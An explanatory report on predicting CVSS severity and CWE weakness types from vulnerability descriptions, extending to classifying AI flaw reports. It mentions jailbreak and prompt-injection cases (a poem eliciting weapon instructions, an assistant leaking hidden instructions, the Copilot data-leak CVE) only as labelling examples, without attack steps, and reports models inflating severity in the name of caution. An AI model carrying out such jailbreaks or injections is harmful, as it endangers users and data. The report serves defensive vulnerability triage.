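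The fine-tuned model got all eight CVSS answers right in 48.8% of records, one wrong in 25.5%, two wrong in 12.7% and three or more wrong in 13.0%. Overall, 87.9% of its answers were correct. If its mistakes were spread evenly and independently, it would get all eight answers right in only about 36% of records (0.879⁸). The mistakes are therefore concentrated in certain records, many of which have very short descriptions. Severity accuracy was 61.7% for the shortest quarter of the descriptions and about 74% for the longer half. One description reads, in full, ".NET, .NET Framework, and Visual Studio Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability", which gives no information about what an attacker needs or can do.

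### Why the test records should be newer than the training records

A random split can put near-duplicate descriptions in both the training set and the test set, so a model can do well by repeating an answer it has already seen. Splitting by date prevents this and is closer to how people would use the model, which is to label new records.

Dixit and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned model on 1,000 randomly chosen records from 2022 and 2023 that they had kept out of training. Comparing the two tests gives a rough idea of how much a record's date affects the results.

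| Measure | 1,000 records from the training years | 36,325 records from 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct severity level | 76.3% | 69.9% |
| Correct CWE type | 74.2% | 70.9% |
| All eight CVSS answers correct | 63.9% | 48.8% |
| Mean absolute error of the score | 0.63 points | 0.85 points |

Near-duplicates probably don't account for the whole gap. The researchers used the same 1,000 records to choose which saved version of the model to keep, which slightly inflates the figures in that column. Products, vocabulary and labelling habits may also have changed by 2024.

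In *Automated Software Vulnerability Assessment with Concept Drift* (2021), Le, Sabir and Babar illustrate changing vocabulary with the word "Android", which first appeared in the NVD in 2008. If the years are mixed at random, a model can learn from records containing that word and then be tested on records written before it appeared. They therefore trained on records up to a given year, tested on the next year's, and repeated this for later years. They also added word fragments to the features, since a new product name may share fragments with words in the training data. Predicting which vulnerabilities attackers will exploit raises the same problem. In *Predicting Exploitation of Disclosed Software Vulnerabilities Using Open-source Data* (2017), a classifier separated exploited from unexploited vulnerabilities much less clearly when the data was split by date than when it was split at random.

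Many of the better results come from random splits. *AutoCVSS* (Sanvito, Arriciati and colleagues, 2025) randomly divided about 27,000 records from January 2023 to April 2024. Its best fine-tuned models got about 93% of the CVSS answers and 79% of the severity levels right, with a mean absolute error of 0.55. These figures are higher than those in the Stanford test, but the models and records also differ, so the split may not be the only reason. For CWE types, *Fine-tuning RoBERTa for CVE-to-CWE Classification* cites an earlier system that reported 94 to 97% on a random split.

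A year's gap between training and testing can also make a model look less accurate than it would be in practice. *VLAI* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2025) describes a severity model that Luxembourg's computer incident response centre runs as a public service and retrains every day. The model was right for 82.8% of its test set, which came from a random split. On recent vulnerabilities that had no score yet, its predictions matched the later official levels about 85% of the time, though the paper doesn't give the number of vulnerabilities. A model retrained every day can legitimately use yesterday's record to label a near-duplicate today, so the accuracy of a frequently updated service could well be higher than 70%.

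### Predicting the answers before the score

A program can predict the score directly from the text, or predict the eight answers and put them into the formula. Sanvito and colleagues prefer the second method because the answers show what produced the score, and nobody can work backwards from a score to the answers. Whether this method also improves accuracy depends on the model, as the Stanford results show.

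| Model | Severity, direct | Severity, from answers | Score error, direct | Score error, from answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 67.1% | 67.1% | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Random forest | 66.9% | 64.0% | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| Fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini | 69.9% | 69.9% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Phi-3.5-mini without fine-tuning (2,000 records) | 20.8% | 43.5% | 1.58 | 2.08 |

With logistic regression, using the formula left severity accuracy unchanged, but it raised the share of truly Critical records found from 50.7% to 73.3% and lowered the share of Critical labels that were correct from 52.1% to 45.4%. The direct scores came from ridge regression, which predicts a number instead of choosing a category. If similar descriptions have sometimes scored 5 and sometimes 9.8, ridge regression tends to predict something in between, so it rarely gives very high or very low scores. A program that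 has to choose between None and Low for each question can't predict a value in between.

The random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, did worse with the formula because its individual answers were less accurate. The formula made no difference to the fine-tuned model, which had learned to write the answers before the score and whose score agreed with those answers 99.8% of the time.

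Without fine-tuning, the same model's score matched its own answers only 3.4% of the time. It also rated 62.4% of the records Critical, when the true share was 13.3%. Calculating the score from its answers with the formula doubled its severity accuracy but increased the average error of its scores, because the answers were also poor. Dixit and colleagues advise against using the model without fine-tuning.

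### What descriptions reveal and what they leave out

Some CVSS questions have one very common answer, so high accuracy on them can mean little. Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *From Description to Score*, allowed for this when they tested six general language models on more than 31,000 CVE records. The models had no extra training, only two worked examples in the prompt. The table compares GPT-5, the best model on seven of the eight questions, with a program that always gives the most common answer. The last column shows how much smaller GPT-5's error rate was than the program's.

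| Base metric | Most common answer | GPT-5 | Reduction in errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User Interaction | 63.3% | 89.0% | 70% |
| Integrity | 37.3% | 78.1% | 65% |
| Attack Vector | 72.7% | 88.0% | 56% |
| Confidentiality | 45.4% | 76.1% | 56% |
| Availability | 39.7% | 68.0% | 47% |
| Privileges Required | 49.5% | 71.6% | 44% |
| Scope | 67.8% | 76.7% | 27% |
| Attack Complexity | 83.9% | 84.7% | 5% |

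GPT-5 predicts well whether an attack requires action by the victim, because descriptions often mention opening a file or visiting a page. It extracts almost no information about Attack Complexity from the descriptions, even though its accuracy on that metric is the third highest in the table. The Stanford models have the same weakness. Their accuracy on Attack Complexity was above 90%, but 94.3% of the 2024 records are labeled Low, and the fine-tuned model predicted High for only 1.8%.

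The Stanford models were least accurate on Privileges Required, at 76.5% for TF-IDF and 78.8% for the fine-tuned model. When the fine-tuned model made exactly one error, it was on Privileges Required in 38% of cases. Writers often say "an attacker" without mentioning whether the attacker needs an account. In CVE-2024-0003, a "malicious user" creates an account on a storage system through a "remote administrative service". The NVD rated the required privileges as High, which gives a score of 7.2. The model predicted None, which raised the score to 9.8 even though its other seven predictions were correct.

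The results differ for Scope, which the Stanford models got right more than 90% of the time and GPT-5 only 76.7%. This is probably because the answer depends on scoring conventions. For example, analysts normally mark cross-site scripting as Scope: Changed, because the bug is in a website but the damage happens in the victim's browser. A model can learn this convention from thousands of labels without relying on the definition of Scope.

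Marchiori, Donadel and Conti (2025), in *Can LLMs Classify CVEs?*, compared seven language models with classifiers trained on embeddings, one metric at a time. The language models did better on Attack Vector and Attack Complexity, and the classifiers did better on the three metrics for damage. *Towards Early Warning of Real-World Vulnerabilities* (2026) suggests that no single model may be best for every metric. But Jafarikhah and colleagues point out that the prompts in this comparison included the CVE identifiers, so a language model could have recalled the published answers. When they added identifiers to their own prompts, accuracy rose sharply for this reason. The classifiers' lead on damage is therefore more convincing than the language models' lead on the other two metrics.

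Language models predict CVSS scores more accurately when the prompt includes labelled examples. In tests by Sanvito and colleagues, GPT-4o got about 75% of the CVSS answers right without examples and 91.5% with the 24 most similar labelled records in the prompt. The fine-tuned models were still slightly better, at about 93%. The records were split randomly into training and test sets, so some of the 24 examples may have been near-duplicates of the record being scored. Prompting is most useful when there are too few labels to train on. Sanvito and colleagues found only 38 suitable labelled records for CVSS version 4.0, and the best language model got 78% of the answers right without any examples.

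Combining several models improves accuracy only slightly. Jafarikhah and colleagues trained classifiers to merge the predictions of all six models, which raised average accuracy from 78.6% for GPT-5 alone to 79.5%. All six were wrong about Availability for the same 28.7% of records. In the Stanford test, at least one of the two main models had the right severity level for 75.8% of records, but reaching that accuracy would require knowing which model to trust for each record.

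These shared mistakes suggest that the descriptions are a bigger obstacle than the models. Models newer than GPT-5 should interpret vague wording better, but they can't determine whether an attacker needs an account if the description omits that detail. They could look it up in the linked sources, as the NVD's analysts do, but none of these tests measured that.

### Too many scores of 9.8

A score of 9.8 means that an attacker can attack over the network, without an account, special conditions or help from a victim, and seriously damage confidentiality, integrity and availability. The fine-tuned model gave this score to 20.0% of the 2024 records, and the NVD gave it to 10.5%. The model's scores were 0.33 points too high on average.

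The details missing from a description are often the ones that would lower the score. Without them, the model seems to assume what is typical for that type of mistake. PhotoShelf's correct score is 6.5, but a model that assumed this SQL injection could also alter data and shut the program down would score it 8.8. If the model also missed the word "logged-in", it would score it 9.8.

Predictions are least accurate for Low-severity records, which make up less than 2% of the training data. The fine-tuned model recognised only 11.4% of the Low records in the test, and its scores for them were wrong by 2.9 points on average, compared with 0.5 for Critical records. One Low record describes a memory error in RoboDK, a program for controlling robots, that may crash the program when it opens a certain file. The NVD scored it 3.3 and the model scored it 7.8. Giving rare severity levels more weight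 in training helps somewhat. It raised the share of Low records that logistic regression recognised from 6.2% to 19.2%.

The labels may also contribute to high scores. According to Sanvito and colleagues, the NVD recommends choosing the most severe answer when information is missing. An analyst who has read the linked sources will need this rule less often than a program given only two sentences.

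Bonhomme and Dulaunoy warn that a vendor could leave a phrase such as "remote code execution" out of a CVE description to get a lower predicted severity.

### Rare weakness types

The 100 most common CWE types in the Stanford training data cover 91.7% of the 2024 records. The TF-IDF model classified none of the other 3,023 records correctly, because Dixit and colleagues had limited it to those 100 types and a category for everything else. The fine-tuned model could predict any type, but it was correct on only 7.0% of these records.

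Overall accuracy barely reflects this failure, since each rare type has so few records. Macro-F1 reflects it better because it is the plain average of the F1 scores for each type, so a type with five records counts as much as cross-site scripting. *Fine-tuning RoBERTa for CVE-to-CWE Classification* reports both measures for a small language model that chooses among 205 types. The model's accuracy was 87.4%, against 84.9% for TF-IDF, but its macro-F1 was 0.61, against 0.45, so its main advantage is on rare types. Even so, its F1 score was below 0.3 on 32 types, nearly all of which had fewer than ten test records.

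Some of the mistakes on more common types hardly matter, such as predicting "heap-based buffer overflow" (CWE-122) where the NVD has the broader "out-of-bounds write" (CWE-787). On a separate benchmark of 1,000 records, the same model predicted the official type 75.6% of the time, or 86.5% if a type directly above or below it in the CWE hierarchy also counted as correct.

### Sorting a queue or replacing an analyst

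The official labels are open to dispute. For the RoBERTa study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 independently assigned a CWE type to every description, and its choice exactly matched the NVD's for 73.1% of the labelled records. The study's author then reviewed 100 of the disagreements and preferred Claude's label in 72 cases and the NVD's in three. In the other 25, both labels were acceptable or the case was unclear. The judgment of one reviewer who isn't a CWE specialist isn't conclusive, but Nong and colleagues also found many debatable NVD labels and some wrong ones. People also disagree about CVSS answers.

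A model that matches 70.9% of the NVD's CWE types is therefore not necessarily wrong about the rest. Some descriptions don't contain enough information to identify the type. The description of CVE-2024-0149, a bug in an NVIDIA driver, mentions only unauthorised access to files, but its official type is "out-of-bounds read". However, disputed labels are a poor explanation for the excess of 9.8 severity scores, because random disagreement would push scores down as often as up.

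The predictions are good enough to help decide which records to review first. The fine-tuned model labelled 7,568 of the 2024 records Critical, including about 3,690 of the 4,800 that truly were. If a reviewer starts with the records labelled Critical, about half of them will be truly Critical, compared with about one in eight in random order. This group leaves out about 1,110 Critical records, but most of the model's errors are off by only one level, so many of these should be among the records labelled High.

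Suggesting a weakness type also works well. The RoBERTa model's top three choices included the right type for 94.7% of records. The figure will be lower for ordinary records because the test excluded every record on which Claude and the NVD disagreed. Even so, an analyst can choose from three suggestions faster than from several hundred types.

The predictions aren't good enough to replace the analyst. More than half of the vectors contain at least one mistake, and the most common one, about whether an attacker needs an account, can turn a High score into a Critical one. Dixit and colleagues advise checking any predicted 9.8 before using it to prioritize a record. *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!* (Pan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a program should show the words and reasoning behind each prediction, since people will have to check it anyway. Security experts who tried the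 paper's system found this evidence useful.

Since the NVD's cutback, though, many new records will have no label unless a model predicts one. A rough label is better than none if the database clearly marks it as a prediction. Otherwise, people may later train new models on it as if an analyst had chosen it, and the bias towards 9.8 could grow.

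## Using those classifiers on raw reports and AI flaws

People write CVE descriptions in a fairly standard form, after they have worked out what is wrong. Reports sent to an AI flaw database are longer, messier and less certain, and the flaw may be in how a model behaves rather than in code. A difference between the texts a classifier learned from and the texts people use it on, called domain shift, usually lowers accuracy. Two studies from 2026 measured how well programs score raw reports of code bugs, but no published study appears to have run a CVE-trained classifier on reports of jailbreaks or biased output.

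### The same bugs in rougher words

Before a vulnerability gets a CVE identifier, people often discuss it on a mailing list, a bug tracker or a bug bounty platform. An early report about libcurl, a data transfer library, included open questions about whether two parts of a program running at once could free the same memory twice, and whether anyone could exploit this. The later description (CVE-2023-27537) simply gives the affected versions and the missing safeguard.

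*Towards Early Warning of Real-World Vulnerabilities* uses 5,581 early reports of vulnerabilities that later received CVE records. The researchers removed CVE identifiers, scores and mentions of official fixes from the public discussions so that a program couldn't find the answer in the text. BERT-Small, a small language model trained on NVD descriptions, had a mean absolute error of 0.89 points on NVD descriptions and 1.31 on early reports, a rise of 47%.

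Two other systems were more accurate on CVE text but lost even more accuracy on the early reports. Their errors rose from a published 0.17 and 0.55 on NVD descriptions to 1.17 and 1.23. So a low error on CVE text is weak evidence that a model will do well on raw reports.

The researchers built a system called VPre to reduce this loss. It works in three steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini discards reports that don't describe a security problem.
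2. A small classifier decides whether each remaining sentence describes a trigger, a consequence or something else. It deletes a sentence only if "something else" has a probability above 90%.
3. GPT-4o-mini predicts the four CVSS answers about how the attack works, and four small classifiers predict Scope and the three kinds of damage.

The deletion rule is cautious because later steps can't recover a lost detail. In a test it removed only 0.7% of the useful sentences, although about 30% of the sentences it kept were not useful.

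The table gives errors on 851 early reports that the researchers had kept out of training.

| Method | Mean absolute error |
| --- | --- |
| BERT-Small trained on NVD descriptions | 1.31 |
| GPT-4o-mini without further training | 1.31 |
| BERT-Small trained on filtered early reports | 0.88 |
| BERT-Medium trained on filtered early reports | 0.81 |
| VPre without the sentence filter | 0.96 |
| VPre | 0.72 |

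About three-quarters of the improvement from 1.31 to 0.72 came from training the same small model on the right kind of text. Filtering also seems to matter, since the error rose to 0.96 without it. But VPre's classifiers were trained on filtered sentences, so unless the researchers retrained them, part of that rise may also be due to domain shift.

The case for splitting the prediction between two kinds of model is weaker. The paper argues that a language model should be better at piecing together facts scattered across a report, such as the attacker's starting access. But in a separate comparison it reports, the classifiers were more accurate on those four answers too. The split lowered the error of the final score from 0.81 to 0.72, but the paper reports no significance test.

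VPre did worse on NVD descriptions, with an error of 0.86, than on the early reports it was built for. Untidy writing is therefore only part of the problem, because a model also does badly on tidy text if it was trained on a different kind.

All 5,581 reports concerned vulnerabilities that later got a CVE record, but a real inbox also contains ordinary bugs. The researchers tested the first step separately on 1,181 vulnerability reports mixed with 45,759 others. GPT-4o-mini found practically all the vulnerabilities, and 98% of the reports it accepted did describe vulnerabilities. But this step probably wouldn't work unchanged for an AI flaw database. The researchers prompted the model to judge whether an attacker's input could plausibly reach a weakness and cross a security boundary, so it would probably discard a report that a hiring model favours men.

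### Half the severity levels right

Bug bounty reports also differ from CVE descriptions in that their writers usually hope for a payment that grows with severity. The report contains steps to reproduce the bug, a proof of concept and a statement of what an attacker could achieve. In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) tested language models on 240 such reports from the platform Huntr. The vendor and the researcher had agreed on a CVSS vector for each.

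The eight models were GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. Feng and colleagues gave most of them four kinds of prompt: a plain request, a request to reason step by step, a request with one worked example, and a combination of the last two. This made 30 combinations of model and prompt.

| Method | Correct severity level |
| --- | --- |
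| Always answering "Medium" | 39.17% |
| TF-IDF with a random forest | 42.92% |
| Best prompted models (GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B) | 49.58% |
| Best fine-tuned model (Qwen2.5-7B) | 56.25% |

With only 240 reports, each figure is uncertain by about six points either way, so the best prompted models may be only slightly better than a word count. The fine-tuned result is probably too high, because Feng and colleagues chose the training settings using the same 240 reports. The fine-tuned Stanford model got 69.9% of levels right on standard CVE text, but the two results aren't directly comparable because the models and records differ.

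The scores were usually too high. Every combination overestimated at least 45.4% of the reports, and one overestimated 91.0%. Another underestimated 47.9%, so it must have overestimated about as often as it underestimated.

The models rarely recognised Low-severity reports. When the prompt contained a worked example but no request for step-by-step reasoning, no model recognised more than one of the 25 Low reports. Seven of the eight models also put too many reports in the High class. Feng and colleagues suggest this happens because one plausible attack is enough to justify a high score, while a low score requires knowing that nothing worse is possible, which reports seldom establish. Models trained on CVE descriptions also missed most Low records, so this weakness isn't limited to bug bounty reports.

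The best prompted combination had an average error of 1.58 points, close to the 1.31 to 1.73 points for five general language models on the early reports in the VPre study. Without training on similar reports, the models in both studies were off by more than a point on average.

All eight models date from early 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Feng and colleagues doubt that capability alone will solve the problem, because DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, did no better than GPT-4o. But this comparison is weak evidence about models nearly two years newer.

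The 240 Huntr reports describe flaws in code. Cross-site scripting accounts for 69 of them, and others describe SQL injection or unsafe file uploads. The results therefore provide little evidence about how well a program would score a jailbreak or a biased answer, even though Huntr now describes itself as a bug bounty platform for AI and machine learning.

### Three ways to misread a report

To find out why the scores were too high, Feng and colleagues studied four reports in depth and compared the models' reasoning with the official answers. They found three recurring mistakes.

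Models often score a possible harm as if it had happened. One report describes a bug that lets an attacker overwrite files, which the attacker might use to plant a login key. The bug itself discloses no data, so the official answer for Confidentiality is None, but every model that gave a usable answer chose High. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was that overwriting files could let an attacker run code, which could expose data.

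The models also mislabel large harm as a change of Scope, which requires the damage to reach a different security authority. In one example from the CVSS specification, a bug in Microsoft Word lets an attacker damage all of a computer's system files. Scope is Unchanged because Word and those files are under the same authority, but all eight models answered Changed. A newer model answered correctly, perhaps only because the example was in its training data.

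When a report leaves out a fact, models tend to score the flaw as if the worst case were true. For example, a report about a software library may not mention whether the vulnerable function is reachable from the internet, since that depends on the programs that use the library. Models often wrote that a report was incomplete and then raised the severity, which GPT-4o described as caution.

Feng and colleagues didn't count these mistakes across all 240 reports, so nobody knows what share of the errors each one explains. They tried two newer models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, on four reports. One report describes a website that lets users change their account's email address without entering a password. Opus gave it a score of 6.1, reasoning that an attacker could change the address, request a new password and take over the account, although the reporter never claims that an attacker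 could do this.

The researchers then had a model rewrite each report under separate headings, including what the attacker gains, what the proof of concept showed, what the reporter claims might follow, and which facts are unknown. Opus gave the rewritten email report a lower score of 4.2. The wording of the rewrite had a large effect, since an earlier version that explicitly said the reporter claimed no takeover scored 2.4.

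It is hard to know which of these scores is best. The NVD scored the email bug 3.5 and Huntr scored it 8.1, apparently because Huntr included the takeover. The two organisations disagreed on three of the four reports. Some of the "errors" among the 240 may therefore be defensible judgements, though not those that contradict the specification, such as the one about Word.

The same prompt also let the models mark an answer as undetermined, and both did so for Attack Vector and Privileges Required on all three reports about libraries. Telling someone who sorts reports that the answer depends on who can call the function is more useful than giving them a confident guess.

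### When the flaw is in the model's behaviour

Changed wording is relatively easy to handle if someone has labelled examples of the new text. The early reports in the VPre study had the same CVSS answers as the later CVE records, so retraining recovered much of the lost accuracy. With a report about a model's behaviour, though, the correct label may not be on the list. The rest of this subsection is inference from how classifiers work.

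A CVE-trained classifier would give the report a CWE type even if none fits. In the sentence "Tern 2 gives weapon instructions if the request is a poem, bypassing its safety restrictions", the words "bypassing" and "restrictions" might lead it to choose a type for broken access control, although the poem doesn't get past a login or open a file. A high confidence score wouldn't show that the label was right, since classifiers can give high scores to texts unlike any they were trained on. Rewriting the report in the style of a CVE description would make it more similar to the training data, but the classifier would still lack a label for the flaw.

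The misreadings that Feng and colleagues found would probably also occur here. A reporter might write that the poem could help someone build a weapon, when the only observed effect is an answer that may be vague or wrong. If the reporter omits the number of trials, a model may treat the poem as if it always works. Keeping the observed answer, the success rate and the feared consequence in separate fields should make both mistakes less likely.

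### Which labels to use

A database could take its labels from at least four existing lists. They describe different things, so the poem fits some much better than others.

| List | What its labels describe | Label for the Tern 2 poem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CWE | A mistake in a product | No good match |
| OWASP's list for language-model applications | A risk to an application | Prompt injection |
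| MITRE ATLAS | An attacker's method | Jailbreak |
| AVID's taxonomy | An area of failure and a stage of development | Probably "model bypass" |

Inventive HQ's *CWE-1446*, a guide to the group of AI-specific weaknesses in MITRE's CWE, lists four members. The most relevant is CWE-1427, which CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, reproduces in full. It applies when a product builds prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish the developer's instructions from the user's input. A recent example is CVE-2026-126767, in which users of a monitoring tool could get its chat assistant to reveal the assistant's hidden instructions.

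According to the guidance for CWE-1427, jailbreaking may need a different CWE type, and so may prompts that include text from an untrusted third party, as when an email assistant reads an attacker's message. So the entry's name suggests a much wider use than its guidance supports. Labellers can attach more than one type. For example, CVE-2026-123653, a prompt injection bug in the tool DeepSeek-Reasonix, has both CWE-1427 and CWE-349, which covers accepting untrusted data together with trusted data.

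The other three entries are narrower. CWE-1039 covers recognition systems that slightly altered inputs can fool, and CWE-1426, according to Cisco, covers failing to check what an AI system produces. MITRE defines CWE-1434 as a choice of model settings that causes an "unacceptably high rate" of wrong or unexpected outputs. That might fit a chatbot whose temperature is too high, but the poem may work at any temperature, in which case the temperature setting would not be the cause.

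MITRE forbids using the group itself, CWE-1446, as a label. According to Inventive HQ's *CWE-1447*, a related group contains 16 general software mistakes that also appear in AI products, including cross-site scripting. Existing classifiers handle these labels best. Because the CWE list keeps changing, a database should record which version its labellers used. MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) announced version 5.0, which changes the list's structure, on 28 October.

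OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common security risks, counts jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection in its 2025 list for language-model applications. The poem is therefore prompt injection under OWASP's list but may not be under CWE's guidance. A program trained on unadjusted labels from both would receive contradictory examples.

ATLAS distinguishes well between jailbreaks and prompt injections because it has separate techniques for them. But it catalogues what attackers do, so a hiring model that favours men without being attacked doesn't fit naturally into ATLAS.

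AVID's taxonomy covers that case. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* presents it as a table of 14 categories under Security, Ethics and Performance, with a separate list of six development stages. One report describes a model that judged the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" differently depending on the country, and it has labels for bias, group fairness and the deployment stage. But the table has no entry called "jailbreak" or "prompt injection", so one person might reasonably file the poem under "model bypass" and another under "physical safety".

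Reporting forms differ in the same way. Of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, three use no standard categories, and the others classify flaws, attackers' tactics, harms, impacts or broad domains. A label for a harm can't simply be converted into a label for a tactic. In *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) call for clear standards on classifying AI-specific weaknesses.

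Until such standards exist, a database can use more than one list. AVID's *Taxonomy Library* treats its own taxonomy as one of several, and Majumdar explains that the same record can have labels from AVID, ATLAS or an organisation's private scheme. A sensible combination would be AVID's categories for what went wrong, ATLAS for the attacker's method if there is an attacker, and CWE for mistakes in code.

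### Counting the labelled examples

Published counts of AI-related CVE records seem to conflict, but they measure different things.

| Count | What it includes |
| --- | --- |
| 330 for 2025 (Cisco Talos) | CVE records related to AI |
| At least 93 (AVID) | CVE records that AVID has republished as reports |
| 29 in all years (CIRCL) | CVE records with the label CWE-1427 |

The larger counts mostly reflect the kind of product affected. An SQL injection bug in LlamaIndex, a toolkit for building language-model applications, is related to AI, but it is the same mistake as PhotoShelf's. Only four of the 93 republished records in AVID have titles that mention getting text into a model's prompt.

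The count of 29 is probably too low as a total for prompt injection, because MITRE added CWE-1427 only in late 2024, some cases belong under other types according to its guidance, and labellers sometimes name the consequence instead of the mistake. Still, 29 records are very few for a classifier to learn from. If all of them were from 2026, they would make up fewer than one in 3,000 of that year's records, so a classifier could miss them all with no visible effect on its overall accuracy.

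Twenty-nine examples are also too few for a convincing test. If a researcher keeps six of them for testing and a classifier labels five correctly, the 95% interval for its true accuracy is 44% to 97%.

The other lists offer little more.

| List | Labelled examples |
| --- | --- |
| OWASP | No collection of its own |
| ATLAS | 89 attack scenarios in one study, which also drew on the AI Incident Database |
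| AVID | 40 older vulnerability entries and several hundred reports |

FLARE-AI's categories of flaw draw on OWASP's lists, but by default it doesn't store the reports people write with it, so it probably can't supply many examples. The figure for ATLAS comes from *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, which also cites a dataset of 500 attacks under ATLAS's name. The AI Incident Database has many more reports, 5,499 by March 2026, but according to the same paper most lack the optional category labels.

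*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* found only ten reports in AVID, but the numbering in AVID's 2026 list now reaches 709. Much of that growth comes from automated tests such as garak's. The list has a run of 66 reports from other sources about jailbreaks and prompt injections. These would be a more useful starting point for a labelled set than the automated reports.

Some of these examples also contain their own labels. The description of CVE-2026-123653 includes the words "improper neutralization of input used for llm prompting", which is the name of CWE-1427. Garak's reports include the name of the test that produced them. A classifier could label nearly all such examples correctly by copying a phrase, then fail on a report from a teacher who has never heard it. Anyone who uses these texts for training should remove the label's name first.

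### A procedure for a few hundred reports

With so few examples, a database's maintainers will have to label some reports themselves. The procedure below uses methods that helped with CVE records and adds precautions against the problems above. No study has tested the whole procedure on AI flaws.

1. Ask a separate question for each kind of label.
2. Allow "cannot tell" and "none of these" as answers.
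3. Have two people label each report independently, and measure their agreement.
4. For each new report, find the most similar labelled reports and give them to a language model with the definitions.
5. Test the program on later reports, unfamiliar systems and unfamiliar sources.

Separate questions let one report have several labels without forcing people to decide which matters most.

| Question | Poem that gets weapon instructions | Email assistant that forwards private messages | Hiring model that favours men |
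| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What did the attacker do? | Jailbreak | Prompt injection | There was no attacker |
| What was the result? | Dangerous instructions | Leaked data | Unfair decisions |
| Where is the fault? | The model | The application, the model or both | Cannot tell |

If many answers are "cannot tell", the reporting form needs another question, and if many are "none of these", the list needs another label. People who tested early versions of FLARE-AI complained that some questions had no "unknown" option, which suggests that reporters need one as much as labellers do.

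The two labellers shouldn't see each other's answers, and the database should keep both sets. Five people labelled tens of thousands of sentences for VPre, but their individual answers weren't kept, so no one can check how well they agreed.

Simple percentages exaggerate agreement on rare labels. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

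Suppose two people read the same 100 reports and each labels five of them "biased output", but only two reports get the label from both. They agree on those two and on the 92 that neither labeled, so their observed agreement is 94%. If each had picked five reports at random, they would agree on average 0.05² + 0.95² = 90.5% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or about 0.37, which is poor. The definition of "biased output" needs rewriting before anyone trains a program to apply it.

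Once people agree on labels for a first batch of reports, a language model can suggest labels for the next. GPT-4o chose CVSS answers much more accurately when Sanvito and colleagues put the 24 most similar labelled records in its prompt. This approach should also suit a database with only a few hundred labels, because it requires no training. Garak's reports on the same model resemble each other even when they cover different tests, so limiting the prompt to one or two examples from each source would help.

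The program should also be able to return "cannot tell", and its results should include how often it does. Suppose it labels 60 of 100 reports, gets 54 right and passes the other 40 to a person. Its labels are 90% accurate, but it has supplied only 54 correct ones. A program that labels all 100 and gets 75 right supplies more correct labels but makes 25 mistakes instead of six. An editor who reviews every suggestion might prefer the second program, but one who publishes labels without review should prefer the first.

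Testing a classifier requires splitting the reports in more than one way. Splitting them by date, as with CVE records, shows how well the classifier handles new kinds of attack. Keeping every report about one model out of training shows whether the classifier has learned to recognise flaws or only the names of models known for them.

Even a test on a new model can be too easy, because a program that learned from garak's reports on Kimi could label those on gpt-oss-20b perfectly by matching the names of garak's tests. The researcher should therefore also keep at least one source out of training, for example by training on garak's results and the jailbreak reports from Mozilla's 0DIN, then testing on reports from ordinary users.

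## Scoring a model flaw with CVSS, metric by metric

A program can learn to predict severity scores only if people can assign them. The eight CVSS questions suit a flaw like PhotoShelf's, where an attacker takes data out of a database. They also suit a prompt injection that leaks email, though scorers may argue over details. For a jailbreak, the score depends mostly on the integrity question, and a careful scorer could defend any of its three answers.

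### The formula

In version 3.1, every answer has a fixed weight.

| Metric | Weights |
| --- | --- |
| Attack Vector (AV) | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.20 |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required (PR) | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 (if Scope is Changed, Low is 0.68 and High is 0.50) |
| User Interaction (UI) | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
| Confidentiality (C), Integrity (I), Availability (A) | None 0, Low 0.22, High 0.56 |

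The three damage answers combine into one number, B:

B = 1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)

The impact depends on B and on the answer for Scope:

Scope Unchanged: impact = 6.42 × B

Scope Changed: impact = 7.52 × (B − 0.029) − 3.25 × (B − 0.02)¹⁵

The other four answers give the exploitability:

exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Under NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, the score is 0 if the impact is zero or less. Otherwise the calculator adds impact and exploitability, multiplies the sum by 1.08 if Scope is Changed, caps the result at 10 and rounds it up to one decimal place. PhotoShelf has an impact of 3.60 and an exploitability of 2.84. Their sum, 6.44, rounds up to a score of 6.5.

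The easiest possible attack has an exploitability of 3.89. If its Scope is Unchanged, it scores 0.0 when it does no damage and at least 5.3 when it does any.

### A prompt injection with two official scores

In June 2025, Microsoft published a CVE record for a prompt injection in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office work. The flaw let an outsider obtain private information. Microsoft's vector describes an easy attack over the network that needs no account and no help from a user. It has Changed for Scope, High for Confidentiality, Low for Integrity and None for Availability, which gives the following result:

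B = 1 − (0.44 × 0.78) = 0.657

impact = 4.72

exploitability = 3.89

score = 1.08 × (4.72 + 3.89) = 9.30, or 9.3 to one decimal place

This matches the 9.3 in the published record, which GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces. But the same page shows that the NVD's analysts scored the flaw 7.5, High instead of Critical. They agreed with Microsoft on six metrics but chose Unchanged for Scope and None for Integrity. Changing only Scope lowers Microsoft's score to 8.2, and changing Integrity as well lowers it to 7.5.

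The record doesn't include a reason for either choice. The disagreement over Scope is probably about whether Copilot and the data it reads fall under the same security authority. The one-sentence description doesn't specify this, so a text model given only the description couldn't reliably determine Scope.

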